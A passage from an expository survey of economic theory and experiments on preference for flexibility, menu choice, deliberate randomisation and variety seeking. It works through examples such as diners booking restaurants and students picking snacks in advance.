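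This matters if we want to say what a person expects to feel or how unsure she is. Dekel and colleagues solved the problem by letting menus include lotteries. Take a menu that offers curry or a coin toss between soup and salad. It is worth 5 on the first account and 4.5 on the second. Now add a coin toss between curry and soup. On the first account she would never have a use for it. On the second she would choose it in mood 2, where it is worth 1.5 and everything else on the menu is worth 1, so the longer menu is worth 5. If she would give up even a little for the extra coin toss, the first account is wrong.

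Dekel and colleagues point out that a diner presumably cares more about a dish's spice, temperature and texture than about its name, and that she rarely knows exactly how it will turn out. Ordering a dish is therefore something of a lottery over those qualities, even though restaurants don't sell explicit lotteries.

Their main result is that, once menus can contain lotteries, a person's ranking of menus has essentially one set of possible future tastes behind it, which they call the subjective state space. The result assumes that in each state she judges lotteries by their expected utility. Suppose two accounts of the same person differ only because one includes an extra mood. We can then construct two menus that are equally good in every other mood but differ in that one. The account that includes the mood implies that she sometimes prefers one such menu to the other, while the other account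 implies that she is always indifferent between them. The two accounts therefore imply different rankings, so at most one of them can match hers.

The ranking has to meet only a few weak conditions for such a set of states to exist. It must be an order, it must be continuous (small changes to a menu never cause jumps in its rank), and she must not be indifferent between all menus. Being allowed to toss a coin between items already on the menu must also make her no better or worse off. This last condition fits the expected-utility assumption, because in any given mood a toss between two dishes is worth the average of the two, so it can never beat the better one.

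Dekel and colleagues could then compare how uncertain people are about their future tastes. If Bob cares about an addition to a menu whenever Alice does, his state space contains all of hers, so its size can serve as a measure of uncertainty. This measure depends on the expected-utility assumption. A diner who knows exactly what she will want should have only one state, but she can come out with several if her taste breaks the expected-utility rules. The simpler test, whether she ranks a menu above each of its items taken alone, is safer here because she will never do so, whatever rules her taste follows.

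### When a shorter menu is better

The 1979 model assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding an option never makes a menu worse. Dekel and colleagues dropped this assumption to allow for people who prefer fewer options, such as diners who ask the waiter to take away the bread basket. They mention three reasons for this preference, which are gaining a strategic advantage by limiting one's own choices, avoiding temptation, and finding long menus hard to think through. Wanting a shorter menu for any of these reasons is called a preference for commitment.

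In their version of the formula, some states can count negatively, so a person choosing a menu in advance values it less if it offers something better in such a state. Suppose a dieter can have a healthy snack, a sweet one and a salty one. In her calm state, the healthy snack is worth 10 to her and the others 4. She may also crave sugar, which makes the sweet snack worth 3 and the others nothing, or crave salt, which makes the salty snack worth 3 and the others nothing. Both cravings count negatively. A menu with only the healthy snack is worth 10. Adding either the sweet or the salty snack lowers its value to 7, and adding both lowers it to 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

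Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier theory of temptation could not describe this dieter because they assumed that combining two menus always gives something ranked between them. Dekel and colleagues allow any number of cravings. When the values add up across states, each state gives her a reason for either flexibility or commitment, but not both.

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, a correction to the 2001 paper, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) showed that the original axioms do not guarantee the additive formula. They constructed a ranking that satisfies all the axioms but has no such formula. They then added a condition that limits how fast a menu's value can change as its contents change. They also proved that this condition is unnecessary when adding options never makes a menu worse, so the additive result for a pure preference for flexibility stands as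 first stated.

A more recently proposed reason for commitment is that others will scrutinise the choice afterwards. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a physician chooses which treatments to make available, then sees a diagnostic report, and later has to answer for not having used the available treatment that turned out best. With two conventional treatments, her average outcome is worth 6. Adding an experimental treatment would raise this to 6.5, because she would use it after a favourable report, but it would also raise the standard that people hold her to. With perfect hindsight, the two conventional treatments would have given 8 on average and all three would have given 10, so the average shortfall grows from 2 to 3.5. If each unit of shortfall lowers her payoff by K, the longer menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K and the shorter one 6 − 2K, so she leaves the experimental treatment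 out when K is more than one third.

Menu choices are therefore better evidence of uncertainty about future choices than of certainty. A person who pays for a longer menu probably expects that her choice could go more than one way. A person who picks the shorter menu may be just as unsure, like the physician, and have some other reason to avoid the extra option. So booking the curry house doesn't show that a diner knows she will want curry.

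### How likely, or how much

Even when the set of states is unique, the ranking of menus does not determine how likely each state is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, calls this the central drawback of earlier work on the subject. Ruth's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can become 0.5 and 0.5 if we adjust the utilities to match. Suppose curry is worth 12 and soup 3.6 in a curry mood, and curry is worth 1.6 and soup 7.2 in a soup mood. The three menus are still worth 6.8, 5.4 and 9.6, so her bookings stay the same, because they depend only on the product of probability and utility.

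How much Ruth values flexibility does not predict how varied her meals will be, which leaves a serious gap for anyone trying to explain varied choices. Soup could add 2.8 to the value of the menu because she has a 0.4 chance of gaining 7 from it, or because she has a 0.01 chance of gaining 280. Her booking is the same in both cases, but she will eat soup twice a week in the first and about once in twenty weeks in the second.

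Sadowski's solution uses events that everyone can observe and that change how likely each taste is. Suppose that half of all days are cold, and that Ruth can book different menus for cold and warm days. We learn from the trades she is willing to make that adding soup to a curry menu is worth three times as much to her on cold days as on warm ones. If the weather affects how often she is in a soup mood but not how much she enjoys soup when she is, then soup moods must be three times as likely on cold days. Suppose we also learn that adding curry to a soup menu is worth half as much on cold days as on warm ones, so that curry moods are half as likely. Both facts can hold only if the probability of a soup mood is 0.6 on cold days and 0.2 on warm days.

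The method works only if the observable events are informative enough. With a finite number of events, there must be as many independent patterns of belief as tastes to tell apart, so two kinds of weather can be enough for two moods but not for three. If the weather made no difference to Ruth's moods, we would learn nothing new from the bookings.

The method also assumes that weather changes only how likely each taste is, not how strong it is. Sadowski proves that this assumption puts no restriction on which menus a person chooses, so Ruth's bookings could never show it to be false. If soup also tastes better to her in cold weather, part of that extra enjoyment will be counted as more frequent soup moods, and the inferred probabilities will be wrong. Sadowski accepts that people's true intensities of taste may not behave as the model assumes.

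Dekel and colleagues suggested a different remedy: bring in something whose value doesn't depend on mood, such as money, and measure the moods against it. They left the details to later work. The most direct approach is to see what Ruth orders on Friday. Ahn and Sarver showed that menu choices and later choices together determine the probabilities, provided she correctly anticipates what she will choose.

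## Checking whether people use the options they keep open

What Ruth orders on Friday can also show something her bookings can't, which is whether she wants the longer menu for the dishes she might order from it or just likes having more to choose from. Suppose that Iris, another customer, doesn't mind which dish she eats. She orders curry out of habit wherever she can get it, and soup or salad where she can't. But she likes having a long list to choose from, so she ranks menus purely by length.

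Iris ranks menus in the same way as the person in Dekel and colleagues' example. Both of their accounts of that person's moods, the first with ties and the second without, therefore fit Iris's bookings, even though she has no moods.

Adding coin tosses to the menu distinguished the two accounts, but it doesn't reliably reveal Iris's motive. If she counted every entry on the menu, she would pay to add a coin toss between two dishes that were already there. That would violate Dekel and colleagues' condition that such a toss makes a menu no better or worse, so her choices would show that she was counting entries. But suppose Iris likes a menu that could please anybody. She imagines three guests whose tastes match the three moods in the second account, and adds up how much each would enjoy their favourite option on the menu. She would then rank all menus as the second account predicts, including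 those with coin tosses, although she never has any of those tastes herself.

But her orders would differ. The table shows how often each person would order each dish if the moods were equally likely and she broke ties evenly.

| Menu | First account | Second account | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, soup | 1/2 curry, 1/2 soup | 1/3 curry, 2/3 soup | Always curry |
| Soup, salad | 1/2 soup, 1/2 salad | 1/3 soup, 2/3 salad | Always soup |
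| Curry, salad | 1/2 curry, 1/2 salad | 2/3 curry, 1/3 salad | Always curry |
| All three | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | Always curry |

A few weeks of orders would separate all three people. Bookings alone could never separate Iris from the second account.

### Options as good in themselves

Iris may have a good reason for her ranking. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) takes up a distinction that the economist Amartya Sen and others had discussed, between the instrumental and the intrinsic value of being free to choose. In Sen's best-known example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but the one who fasts could have eaten. Sen thinks this matters to how well each of them is doing.

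Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a ranking of menus that measured only how much freedom each one offers. They started from three axioms:

- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

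Together these axioms imply that menus must be ranked by the number of dishes they contain. Curry alone ties with soup alone, so if we add salad to both, curry and salad ties with soup and salad. Repeating this step shows that all menus of equal length tie. Curry and salad also beats curry alone, so if we add soup to both, three dishes beat two. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle".

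The usual objection is that trivial options then count as much as important ones. A kitchen that serves its curry in ten colours of bowl would offer more freedom than one that serves curry, soup and salad. Three spoiled dishes would also offer as much freedom as three good ones. Klemisch-Ahlert therefore considers comparing menus by the range their options span, so that an option between two others need not add anything. Another solution is to count only the options that someone could reasonably want. An option's value then depends on tastes again, but these need not be the tastes of the person with the menu. Iris's imagined guests have such tastes, so her menu can offer her more freedom because of a salad she will never order.

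The mathematics fits either view of what options are for. Ryan (2012), in lecture slides on freedom rankings, reads "A ranks at least as high as B" as "A provides at least as much freedom of opportunity as B". He notes that such a ranking can be equivalent to a simple rule, such as counting the options, or to the existence of something like a utility function. Kreps's formula has the second form. Whether we should call its value freedom or expected enjoyment depends on what the person does with her options.

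### Paying for an option and then picking it

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, turned this into a formal test. They assume that we can observe how a person ranks menus and how often she picks each item from each menu. Their central condition is that if she strictly prefers a menu with an added option to the same menu without it, she must sometimes pick that option. In symbols, if A ∪ {p} ≻ A, then λ(p) > 0, where A is the original menu, p is the added option and λ(p) is the probability that she picks p from the longer menu.

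Ahn and Sarver prove that, for people who satisfy the basic conditions of the model, this is the same as caring only about what they end up choosing. If two menus lead such a person to pick the same things equally often, she is indifferent between them. As they put it, "availability per se is not desirable". Iris fails this condition when she pays extra to have soup on a menu from which she always orders curry.

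The test also requires the converse, that if she sometimes picks an option, she should have been willing to pay for it to be on the menu. This needs an exception for ties. If a kitchen puts out two identical plates of curry, she might take either, but she wouldn't pay to have the second plate there. Ahn and Sarver therefore apply the condition only when she would still sometimes pick the option after small changes to it and to the rest of the menu. She would never take the second plate if it held slightly less curry, so the condition doesn't apply to it.

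If a person meets both conditions, a single set of possible tastes, with a single set of probabilities, explains both her bookings and her orders. Ahn and Sarver interpret failures of the two conditions differently. If a diner places no value on having soup available but then orders it on a third of evenings, they would say that she has tastes she didn't foresee when she booked. If she pays to have soup available but never orders it, they suggest that she has "a pure preference for freedom of choice", although they leave the analysis of such people to later work.

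The second failure has another possible explanation, which they raise with a diner who wants both steak and salad to be available and then always orders steak. She may have been wrong to expect a taste for salad. On the evidence of one month, we can't tell her from Iris. Over a longer period, the diner who misjudged herself should notice that she never eats salad and stop paying for it, whereas Iris would have no reason to stop. (Ahn and Sarver mention learning of this kind as a difficulty for their own test, since people may change their bookings once an unforeseen taste has surprised them.)

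Rare tastes can also make this check misleading. A diner who wants soup one evening in a hundred has about a 37 percent chance of ordering none in a hundred visits (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). She would then seem to have paid for an option she had no use for, although she meets the condition.

More seriously, the test detects a liking for options only when someone never uses them. Suppose a diner values adding soup to the curry menu at 2.8, as Ruth does, and orders soup on 40 percent of evenings. Ahn and Sarver's method takes the probability from her orders, so it puts her gain from soup on those evenings at 2.8 ÷ 0.4 = 7. But if half of the 2.8 is pleasure in the longer list, soup gains her only 3.5, and her bookings for these two menus and her orders would be the same. One way to avoid this problem is to offer her a dish that she never orders. If she pays for it and goes on paying, she must value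 the longer list for some reason other than eating from it.

### An experiment with work contracts

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested the conditions with paid work. They recruited 239 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Each session lasted up to 15 minutes, and a contract set the pay. The Low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, the High contract paid $0.40 for 50, and the Flex contract let the worker do either. Each contract was in effect a menu, and it made sense to stop at 0, 20 or 50 sums.

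Every worker first did one session under each contract, in random order. Dean and McNeill then asked workers to choose between pairs of contracts, with small side payments attached to one or the other. They picked one of these choices at random, and the worker did a final session under the contract she had chosen. A worker strictly preferred flexibility if she would give up at least a cent to have Flex rather than Low, and at least a cent to have Flex rather than High.

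Dean and McNeill dropped 115 workers whose answers suggested inattention, such as turning down a side payment larger than any contract could earn them. Of the remaining 124, 35 percent strictly preferred flexibility in the basic version. The workers also considered three versions with the low target set at 15, 10 or 5 sums, and 48 percent showed the preference in at least one of the four versions. This is a more generous measure because it gives each worker four chances to show the preference. The screening doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since 43 percent of all 239 workers strictly preferred flexibility in the basic version. Only 6 percent of the 124 workers would pay for a shorter menu.

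The workers would pay 3.9 cents on average to add a low target of 20 sums, and 5.4 cents to add one of 5 sums. If they had cared only about the number of options, they would have paid the same for both.

Workers also tended to use the options they would pay for. Among those who would pay to add the 20-sum target to the High contract, 37 percent did 20 sums in their Flex session, compared with 9 percent of those who wouldn't pay. For adding the 50-sum target to the Low contract, the figures were 77 and 42 percent. The reverse also held fairly well. Of the workers who did 20 sums under Flex, 83 percent would pay for the 20-sum target, and 71 percent of those who did 50 sums would pay for the 50-sum target. Excluding workers who were indifferent between all the contracts raises these figures to 96 and 83 percent.

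These results support Ahn and Sarver's model for the group, but they are weaker evidence about any single worker. Each person chose only once from each assigned contract, so Dean and McNeill had to pool people with similar preferences. Of the 43 workers who wanted flexibility, 12 did 20 sums under Flex, 28 did 50 and 3 did none. We would expect something like this if their willingness to work changed from one session to the next, but also if 12 of them always did 20 sums, 28 always did 50, and all of them just liked having both targets on offer. The Flex session also came before the questions about contracts, so the figures show that people will pay for options they have already used, but not that they use options after paying for them.

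Dean and McNeill considered whether workers wanted Flex because they feared running out of time. This seems unlikely, because workers who, in at least one session, had been too slow to finish 50 sums wanted flexibility less often than the others (17 percent compared with 39 percent).

A further experiment gives better evidence that uncertainty made workers want flexibility. It had 149 workers, of whom 61 passed a stricter version of the screening. The high target was now 30 sums, 70 sums, or a lottery between the two with even odds, which the computer settled after the worker chose a contract but before she began work. With the lottery, 41 percent strictly preferred flexibility, compared with 23 percent when they knew the target would be 30 and 16 percent when they knew it would be 70. A worker who simply likes having two targets should like having them in all three cases, so uncertainty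 must account for at least some of the demand. But this uncertainty was about the job, and workers could respond to it even if their tastes never changed. Workers who wanted flexibility even when they knew the target may have been unsure how they would feel about the sums, or they may have been like Iris.

### Varying one's choices on purpose

In Ahn and Sarver's model, a person's choice changes only when their taste changes, unless the options are tied. If Ruth orders curry on Monday and soup on Tuesday, and the two weren't tied, the model implies that her mood changed. But people also give different answers to the same question when their mood has had hardly any time to change.

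Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one hard question, one lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens with equal chances and the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, at 20 tokens to the dollar. The students first answered each question several times, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. Later they answered most of the questions three times in a row, after being told about the repetition. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, so a student couldn't be paid from both lotteries by varying her answers.

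Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repeats were far apart, and 71 percent did when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all of the changes were on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median response took 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds for each repeat, which leaves little time to reconsider. Students were asked afterwards to explain their choices, and two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 who had varied their answers in a row. Of these, 41 said that they did it on purpose, and most of the 41 mentioned hedging or diversification.

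On one occasion for each question, students could also spend a token (5 cents) to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries, and 29 percent did so at least once. Under expected utility nobody should do this, since a toss is never better than the better lottery. Someone who expected to want the toss would also break Dekel and colleagues' condition on coin tosses. In one model that allows paying for a toss, a person has several ways of valuing money and judges each lottery by the least favourable of them. If each lottery looks bad on a different valuation, a mixture of the two may not look too bad on either.

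Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate. This depends on tastes staying the same from one screen to the next, and they accept that their data can't rule out a new shock to taste at every question. The behaviour seems robust. With ten times the stakes, half of 26 students changed their answers to a single question asked three times in a row. So did 34 percent of 47 students who chose between payments at different dates, and 42 percent of 57 who chose how to divide money among themselves and two others.

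If people mix because they like the mixture, they should choose it again when they get the chance. Adeney (2026) tested this with 900 online participants in *Motivating Mixtures*. In the main version, a participant first used a slider to combine two lotteries, say 70 percent of lottery A and 30 percent of lottery B. Later she used the slider again to combine lottery A with her own mixture. If she liked her mixture best, she should now put all the weight on it. If the 70 percent only reflected a leaning towards A, with some noise, she should lean towards A again, since her mixture contains some of the lottery she likes less.

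About half of the answers in the first part were mixtures, with some weight on both lotteries. Adeney found that 14.8 percent of these fitted a liking for mixtures in the second part, even when he counted 90 percent of the weight as all of it. Random slider positions would fit it 18.2 percent of the time. Noisy choice, which Adeney calls stochastic choice, fitted 75.7 percent of the answers. But that category is so broad that random positions would fit it 59.6 percent of the time, or 68.5 percent if they had the same spread as the actual answers in the first part. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a liking for mixtures than for any particular theory of noise.

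Even the evidence against a liking for mixtures is incomplete. In another version, Adeney told participants that the lotteries they had specified would appear again, and the share who fitted a liking for mixtures rose to 23.7 percent, above the random benchmark. Perhaps many participants who weren't told this hadn't recognised their own mixtures. The message, which referred to a "preferred lottery", may also have prompted people to choose that lottery again. Participants put less weight on lotteries with many possible outcomes, and a mixture has at least as many outcomes as either of its parts, so some may have avoided their mixture because it was harder to read.

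Adeney's results and those of Agranov and Ortoleva can be partly reconciled. A student who can't tell which of two lotteries is better may vary her answers on purpose without valuing the variety itself. This fits the finding that students changed their answers mostly on the hard questions. It explains less well why more than a quarter of the students paid for a coin toss. Neither experiment bears directly on Nadia, who has both curry and soup in her week, because each participant received at most one of the lotteries they had mixed, so nobody could enjoy having some of each.

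Noise also makes Ahn and Sarver's test too easy to pass. A person who chooses noisily will eventually pick almost any option that is nearly as good as her favourite. If Iris were a little less set in her habits, she would sometimes order soup by mistake instead of her usual curry. Under the test, this would count as evidence that she had wanted soup on the menu in case she felt like it, even though she would still be booking restaurants because she likes long menus.

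## Choosing several items at once for later

Most shopping falls between booking a restaurant and ordering dinner. A shopper buys several items in one trip and eats them over the following days, so she is choosing now for tastes she will have later. A mixed basket doesn't necessarily mean she was hedging, because, as Ruth's order for five dinners showed, being unsure of one's future tastes isn't enough to make hedging worthwhile.

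### When hedging pays

Suppose Clara is buying two snacks for next week. She will like either only almonds (probability 0.6) or only biscuits (probability 0.4), and she won't find out which until after she buys the snacks. If a snack she likes is worth 1 and one she doesn't like is worth nothing, two packets of almonds have an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. One of each always gives her one snack she likes, which is worth 1. So she should buy two packets of almonds, even though there is a 40 percent chance that she will like neither.

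Suppose that a second snack Clara likes adds only 0.2, because one treat a week is nearly enough for her. Two packets of almonds are then worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, while one of each is still worth 1, so she should hedge. If the second snack adds d, she should hedge when 0.6 × (1 + d) is less than 1, so d must be below two thirds. If she were 90 percent sure of liking almonds, d would have to be below about 0.11, and if she were certain, she would never hedge. Hedging therefore makes sense for Clara only if she is uncertain what she will like and a second snack adds less value than the first.

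Her taste also has to last from one occasion to the next for mixing to make sense. Suppose that each day she likes only almonds, with a 0.6 chance, or only biscuits, regardless of what she liked the day before, and that she must decide in advance what to eat each day. With almonds on both days, she has a 0.84 chance of liking at least one snack and a 0.36 chance of liking both. With one of each, the chances are 0.76 and 0.24. Almonds twice is better on both counts, so she shouldn't mix, however little she gains from liking a second snack.

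Many people mix their choices even when repeating one choice would be better. In *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, Rubinstein studied tasks like guessing the colours in five independent spins of a roulette wheel with 60 percent red slots and 40 percent white, with $1 for each correct guess. Guessing red five times gives the best chance of winning at least $1, at least $2, and so on up to $5, so even a very cautious person should do it. Guessing three reds and two whites lowers the expected winnings from $3 to $2.60. Yet Rubinstein's subjects diversified even when they knew the odds, and more so when they didn't.

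### More variety when choosing in advance

Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, compared simultaneous choice, in which a person picks several items of the same kind in advance for several occasions, with sequential choice, in which the person picks each item on its own occasion. In one experiment, people chose a snack for each of three days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 percent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 percent of those who chose each snack on the day.

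Read and Loewenstein called this gap the diversification bias. To test whether it was a bias, they repeated the experiment with 378 students in 16 university classes that met weekly. The students chose from six snacks, including Snickers bars, Oreo cookies and tortilla chips. The table gives the average number of different snacks that students in each group picked, where 1 means the same snack every week and 3 means no repeats.

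| Group | Procedure | Average number of different snacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Chose each week, without knowing that there would be more choices | 1.61 |
| Sequential with reminders | Knew about all three choices and saw the earlier ones | 1.66 |
| Sequential with predictions | Predicted the later choices in the first week | 1.94 |
| Simultaneous | Chose all three snacks in the first week | 2.27 |
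| Simultaneous, tasting first | Tried every snack before choosing | 2.29 |
| Simultaneous, tasting afterwards | Knew they would get samples of everything straight after choosing | 2.14 |
| Simultaneous, after an imaginary choice | First imagined receiving all three snacks at once | 2.35 |

In the standard groups, 25 of the 56 students who chose in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 3 of the 41 who chose each week.

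The students who chose in advance didn't want all of this variety when the time came. In the second and third weeks, Read and Loewenstein asked them whether they would prefer a different snack to the one they had scheduled, although they couldn't switch. Among the 84 students with complete answers, the average number of different snacks fell from 2.09 in their original choices to 1.8 in their revised preferences. Of the 37 who wanted at least one change, 31 wanted less variety. Random changes of mind would usually have increased variety, since there were six snacks to choose from.

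### Which explanation fits

Simonson suggested that people who choose in advance hedge because they are risk-averse and unsure of their preferences. As noted earlier, tasting the snacks first didn't reduce variety, though students were still unsure what they would feel like eating in two weeks. However, uncertainty about passing moods isn't a good reason to choose a fixed mixture. Uncertainty about whether they like a snack at all could justify one, but tasting mostly removes it.

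The results don't support learning as an explanation either. Reminding students who chose each week what they had eaten made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that they also wanted variety but had lost track. Read and Loewenstein found that people took less time to choose four chocolate bars when all four had to be identical, whereas Simonson had suggested that picking several different items is quicker and easier than picking several of the same kind.

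They favoured two other explanations, both of which imply that people make a mistake. One is that people overestimate how tired they will be of their favourite. A second Snickers straight after the first isn't very appealing, but a week later it may be as good as ever. Read and Loewenstein argued that people choosing in advance treat the week as if it were much shorter, which they called time contraction. They cited an experiment by Kahneman and Snell (1992) in which people ate yogurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven consecutive days. The participants expected to like both much less by the end, but they liked the yogurt more than on the first day, and their liking for the music fell less than predicted.

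The order of the snacks supports this explanation. A student who expects to be tired of her favourite next week, but ready for it again the week after, will schedule it first and last with something else in between. Among students who picked exactly two kinds in advance, 49 of 75 used this order, which Read and Loewenstein call ABA. In the sequential groups without predictions, only 10 of 36 did.

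Read and Loewenstein also tried to make the length of the gap harder to ignore. They asked 122 graduate students to imagine choosing snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who answered about days first picked 2.32 different snacks for the days and 1.90 for the weeks. Those who answered about weeks first picked 2.17 for the weeks and 2.22 for the days. The students seem to have noticed how long a week was only when they had just thought about a day. When 61 undergraduates chose snacks they would actually receive, those who had first considered days picked 2.00 different snacks for the weeks, compared with 2.29 for those who hadn't. The difference was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant.

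The other explanation is choice bracketing, which means that people choose differently when they face choices together than when they face them separately. A balanced selection seems natural to someone choosing three snacks at once, but someone choosing one snack takes her favourite. Read and Loewenstein tested this on Halloween with 38 children who visited two neighbouring houses. Some could take two chocolate bars at one house, and the others could take one bar at each. Both houses offered Three Musketeers and Milky Way, and less than a minute passed between the two choices. All 13 children who took both bars at one house took one of each kind, compared with 12 of the 25 who chose at separate houses.

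Satiation can't explain this result, because no child ate the first bar before picking the second. Neither can hedging or learning, since every child ended up with two bars to eat later and had the same reasons to mix them. The sample was small, and Read and Loewenstein assigned the children to groups by the direction they were walking, which is less reliable than full randomisation, but the difference between the groups was very large.

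*Which Is Better*, a later study by Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), also suggests that the extra variety is a mistake. People made two choices between audio tracks, to be heard one after the other. They were more likely to pick varied sets when they chose both tracks at once, but they liked the sets with little variety best.

Together, these experiments support bracketing and overestimated satiation over hedging, learning and forgetfulness. This complicates the division between intrinsic and instrumental variety seeking. A student who schedules crackers because she wrongly expects to tire of Snickers is seeking variety instrumentally, but it doesn't get her what she wants. A child who takes one of each because the two choices were offered together may have no purpose in mind.

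### Buying a stock to choose from

The students in these experiments had to say which snack they would eat on which day, but shoppers normally store what they buy and decide later. Walsh (1995) showed in *Flexibility in Consumer Purchasing for Uncertain Future Tastes* that this gives them a good reason to buy a mixture. Someone who maximises expected utility can do better with an assortment than with the same number of any single item, because at each meal she can use information about her tastes that she didn't have in the shop.

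In the menu example, a curry is worth 6.8 to Ruth on average and a soup 5.4, and each evening she has a 0.6 chance of a curry mood. Suppose she buys two dinners to freeze for two evenings. Two curries are worth 2 × 6.8 = 13.6. If she buys one of each, she can eat whichever suits her on the first evening and has the other on the second. If she starts in a curry mood, she gets 10 from the curry and can expect 5.4 from the soup. If she starts in a soup mood, she gets 9 from the soup and can expect 6.8 from the curry. The mixed pair is therefore worth 0.6 × 15.4 + 0.4 × 15.8 = 15.56 on average. If she had to fix the order in advance, it would be worth only 12.2, less than two curries.

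A flexible stock can justify choosing a mixture even if value does not diminish and moods last only one evening. It is valuable for the same reason a menu is, though eating an item removes it from the list.

Fox, Norman and Semple (2018), in *Choosing an n-Pack of Substitutable Products*, derived a simple formula for the value of such a stock. They give the formula in the paper's appendix:

V = ln(n!) − Σ ln(k_i!) + Σ k_i U_i.

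Here n is the number of items in the pack, k_i is the number of units of product i, and U_i is the expected utility of one unit of it. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The last term is the total expected utility of the items. The other two terms together are the logarithm of the number of orders in which the person could consume the pack, so they measure how much choice she keeps. The unit of utility reflects how much tastes vary by chance.

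Suppose strawberry yogurt is worth 1.5 more than vanilla in these units. In a pack of two, replacing one strawberry with a vanilla adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the value of choice but loses 1.5, so the shopper should buy two strawberries. In a pack of five, the same replacement adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61, so it is worth making. A larger pack can therefore justify a flavour that she would never buy in a small one. This may explain why Simonson and Winer (1992) found that variety in families' yogurt purchases rose with the number bought, and that large purchases often contained unusual flavours the family never bought separately. Read and Loewenstein treat this finding as a sign of bias.

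In *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, Fox and Semple (2024) tested a theory of this kind, partly on panel data about yogurt purchases. They conclude that both the sets people choose and the way they consume them fit models of uncertainty about future preferences, and that the consumption choices don't fit variety seeking or a diversification bias. This seriously challenges the view that a mixed shopping basket is a mistake. The theory doesn't explain Read and Loewenstein's classroom results, because the students had assigned each snack to a date and had no stock to choose from. Perhaps the students were following a habit that serves them well in supermarkets, though the experiments didn't test this.

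Walsh also showed that someone eating from a stock may pass over the item she would enjoy most now because she expects to enjoy it even more later. Suppose Ruth has one curry and one soup left, and this evening curry is worth 6 to her and soup 5. If she eats the curry, she gets 6 now and expects 5.4 from the soup tomorrow, a total of 11.4. If she eats the soup, she gets 5 now and expects 6.8 from the curry tomorrow, a total of 11.8. She should therefore eat the soup, although she would enjoy the curry more this evening.

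She is only saving the curry, though an observer might think she wanted variety for its own sake, like the people in Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman's study who favoured varied sequences containing less-preferred items. If the freezer had plenty of both, she would have no reason to save the curry, so a researcher who wants to identify intrinsic variety seeking should make sure that the favourite can't run out.

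### Variety from random choice

People who choose in advance may also pick more variety simply because their choices for the future are more random. Salisbury and Feinberg (2008) proposed this explanation in *Future Preference Uncertainty and Diversification* and called the extra randomness temporal stochastic inflation. They start from a standard model in which a person's impression of each item is its usual value to her plus random noise, and she picks the item with the best impression. If the noise is greater for future choices, she will pick her favourite less often, even though she likes it just as much.

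Suppose a student choosing between two snacks for today picks her favourite 90 percent of the time. If she chooses on three separate days, she gets a mixture 27 percent of the time. If she chooses all three in advance, and the noise for the second and third snacks is twice as large and follows a bell curve, her chance of picking the favourite on each of those two days falls to about 74 percent. Her chance of a mixture rises to about 50 percent, even though her tastes haven't changed and she doesn't expect to tire of either snack.

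The size of this effect depends on how much she prefers the favourite. If she much prefers it, doubling the noise will hardly ever change her choice. If she likes the two snacks equally, she already picks each one half the time, and more noise can't make her choices more even. Salisbury and Feinberg's simulations showed that relative attractiveness, uncertainty about attractiveness and the degree of inflation all strongly influenced the size of the gap. The simulated gaps were similar in size to those earlier studies had attributed to shifts in preference alone. According to a press summary, *New model explains why we overestimate our future choices* (2008), they also compared the simulations with data from undergraduates.

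This shows that extra noise could produce the gap, but not that it does. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* (2010), Salisbury and Feinberg estimated that the noise increased by about a factor of two for future choices. They interpreted the noise as consumers' uncertainty about how much they would like each item.

Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Temporal Inflation Parameters in Stochastic Models of Judgment*, objected to that interpretation on the grounds that uncertainty is different from error. Most people are very unsure whether a fair coin will land heads, but if asked repeatedly how likely it is, they will keep saying one half. Likewise, a rational person who is unsure about her future tastes would make the same choice every time she faced the same options. She might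 choose a mixture if it was the best hedge, but not because of random error in her judgment.

Their other main objection is that choices alone can't show that the noise has increased. Choices depend on the difference in value relative to the noise, so halving all the values has the same effect as doubling the noise. A student may simply care half as much about a snack she will get next week as about one she will get today, which economists call discounting. Losing half the value in a week or two would be an extreme discount rate, but Hutchinson and colleagues point out that studies of short delays often find such rates.

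Ratings can help separate the two explanations. If people's impressions of future items are noisier, their ratings should be more spread out, but if they just care less about the future, the spread should stay the same. Hutchinson and colleagues took 16 comparisons from earlier studies in which people rated how much they preferred one option to another, either for the near future or for later. If the noise had doubled, the ratio of the later standard deviation to the near-future one should have been about 2. The ratios ranged from 0.60 to 1.21, and most were close to 1.

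Noise should also bring the shares of two options closer to 50 percent. In one of the studies, people chose between two brands of potato chips that they would actually receive. The more popular brand's share instead rose from 63 percent for immediate consumption to 76 percent for the end of the semester, though the change was only marginally significant. Hutchinson and colleagues think people give more weight to some features of a product than others when they choose for later. They admit this wouldn't explain Salisbury and Feinberg's data, because the snacks didn't differ in the relevant ways. They describe their reanalysis as mainly illustrative, and most of the studies in it weren't about variety.

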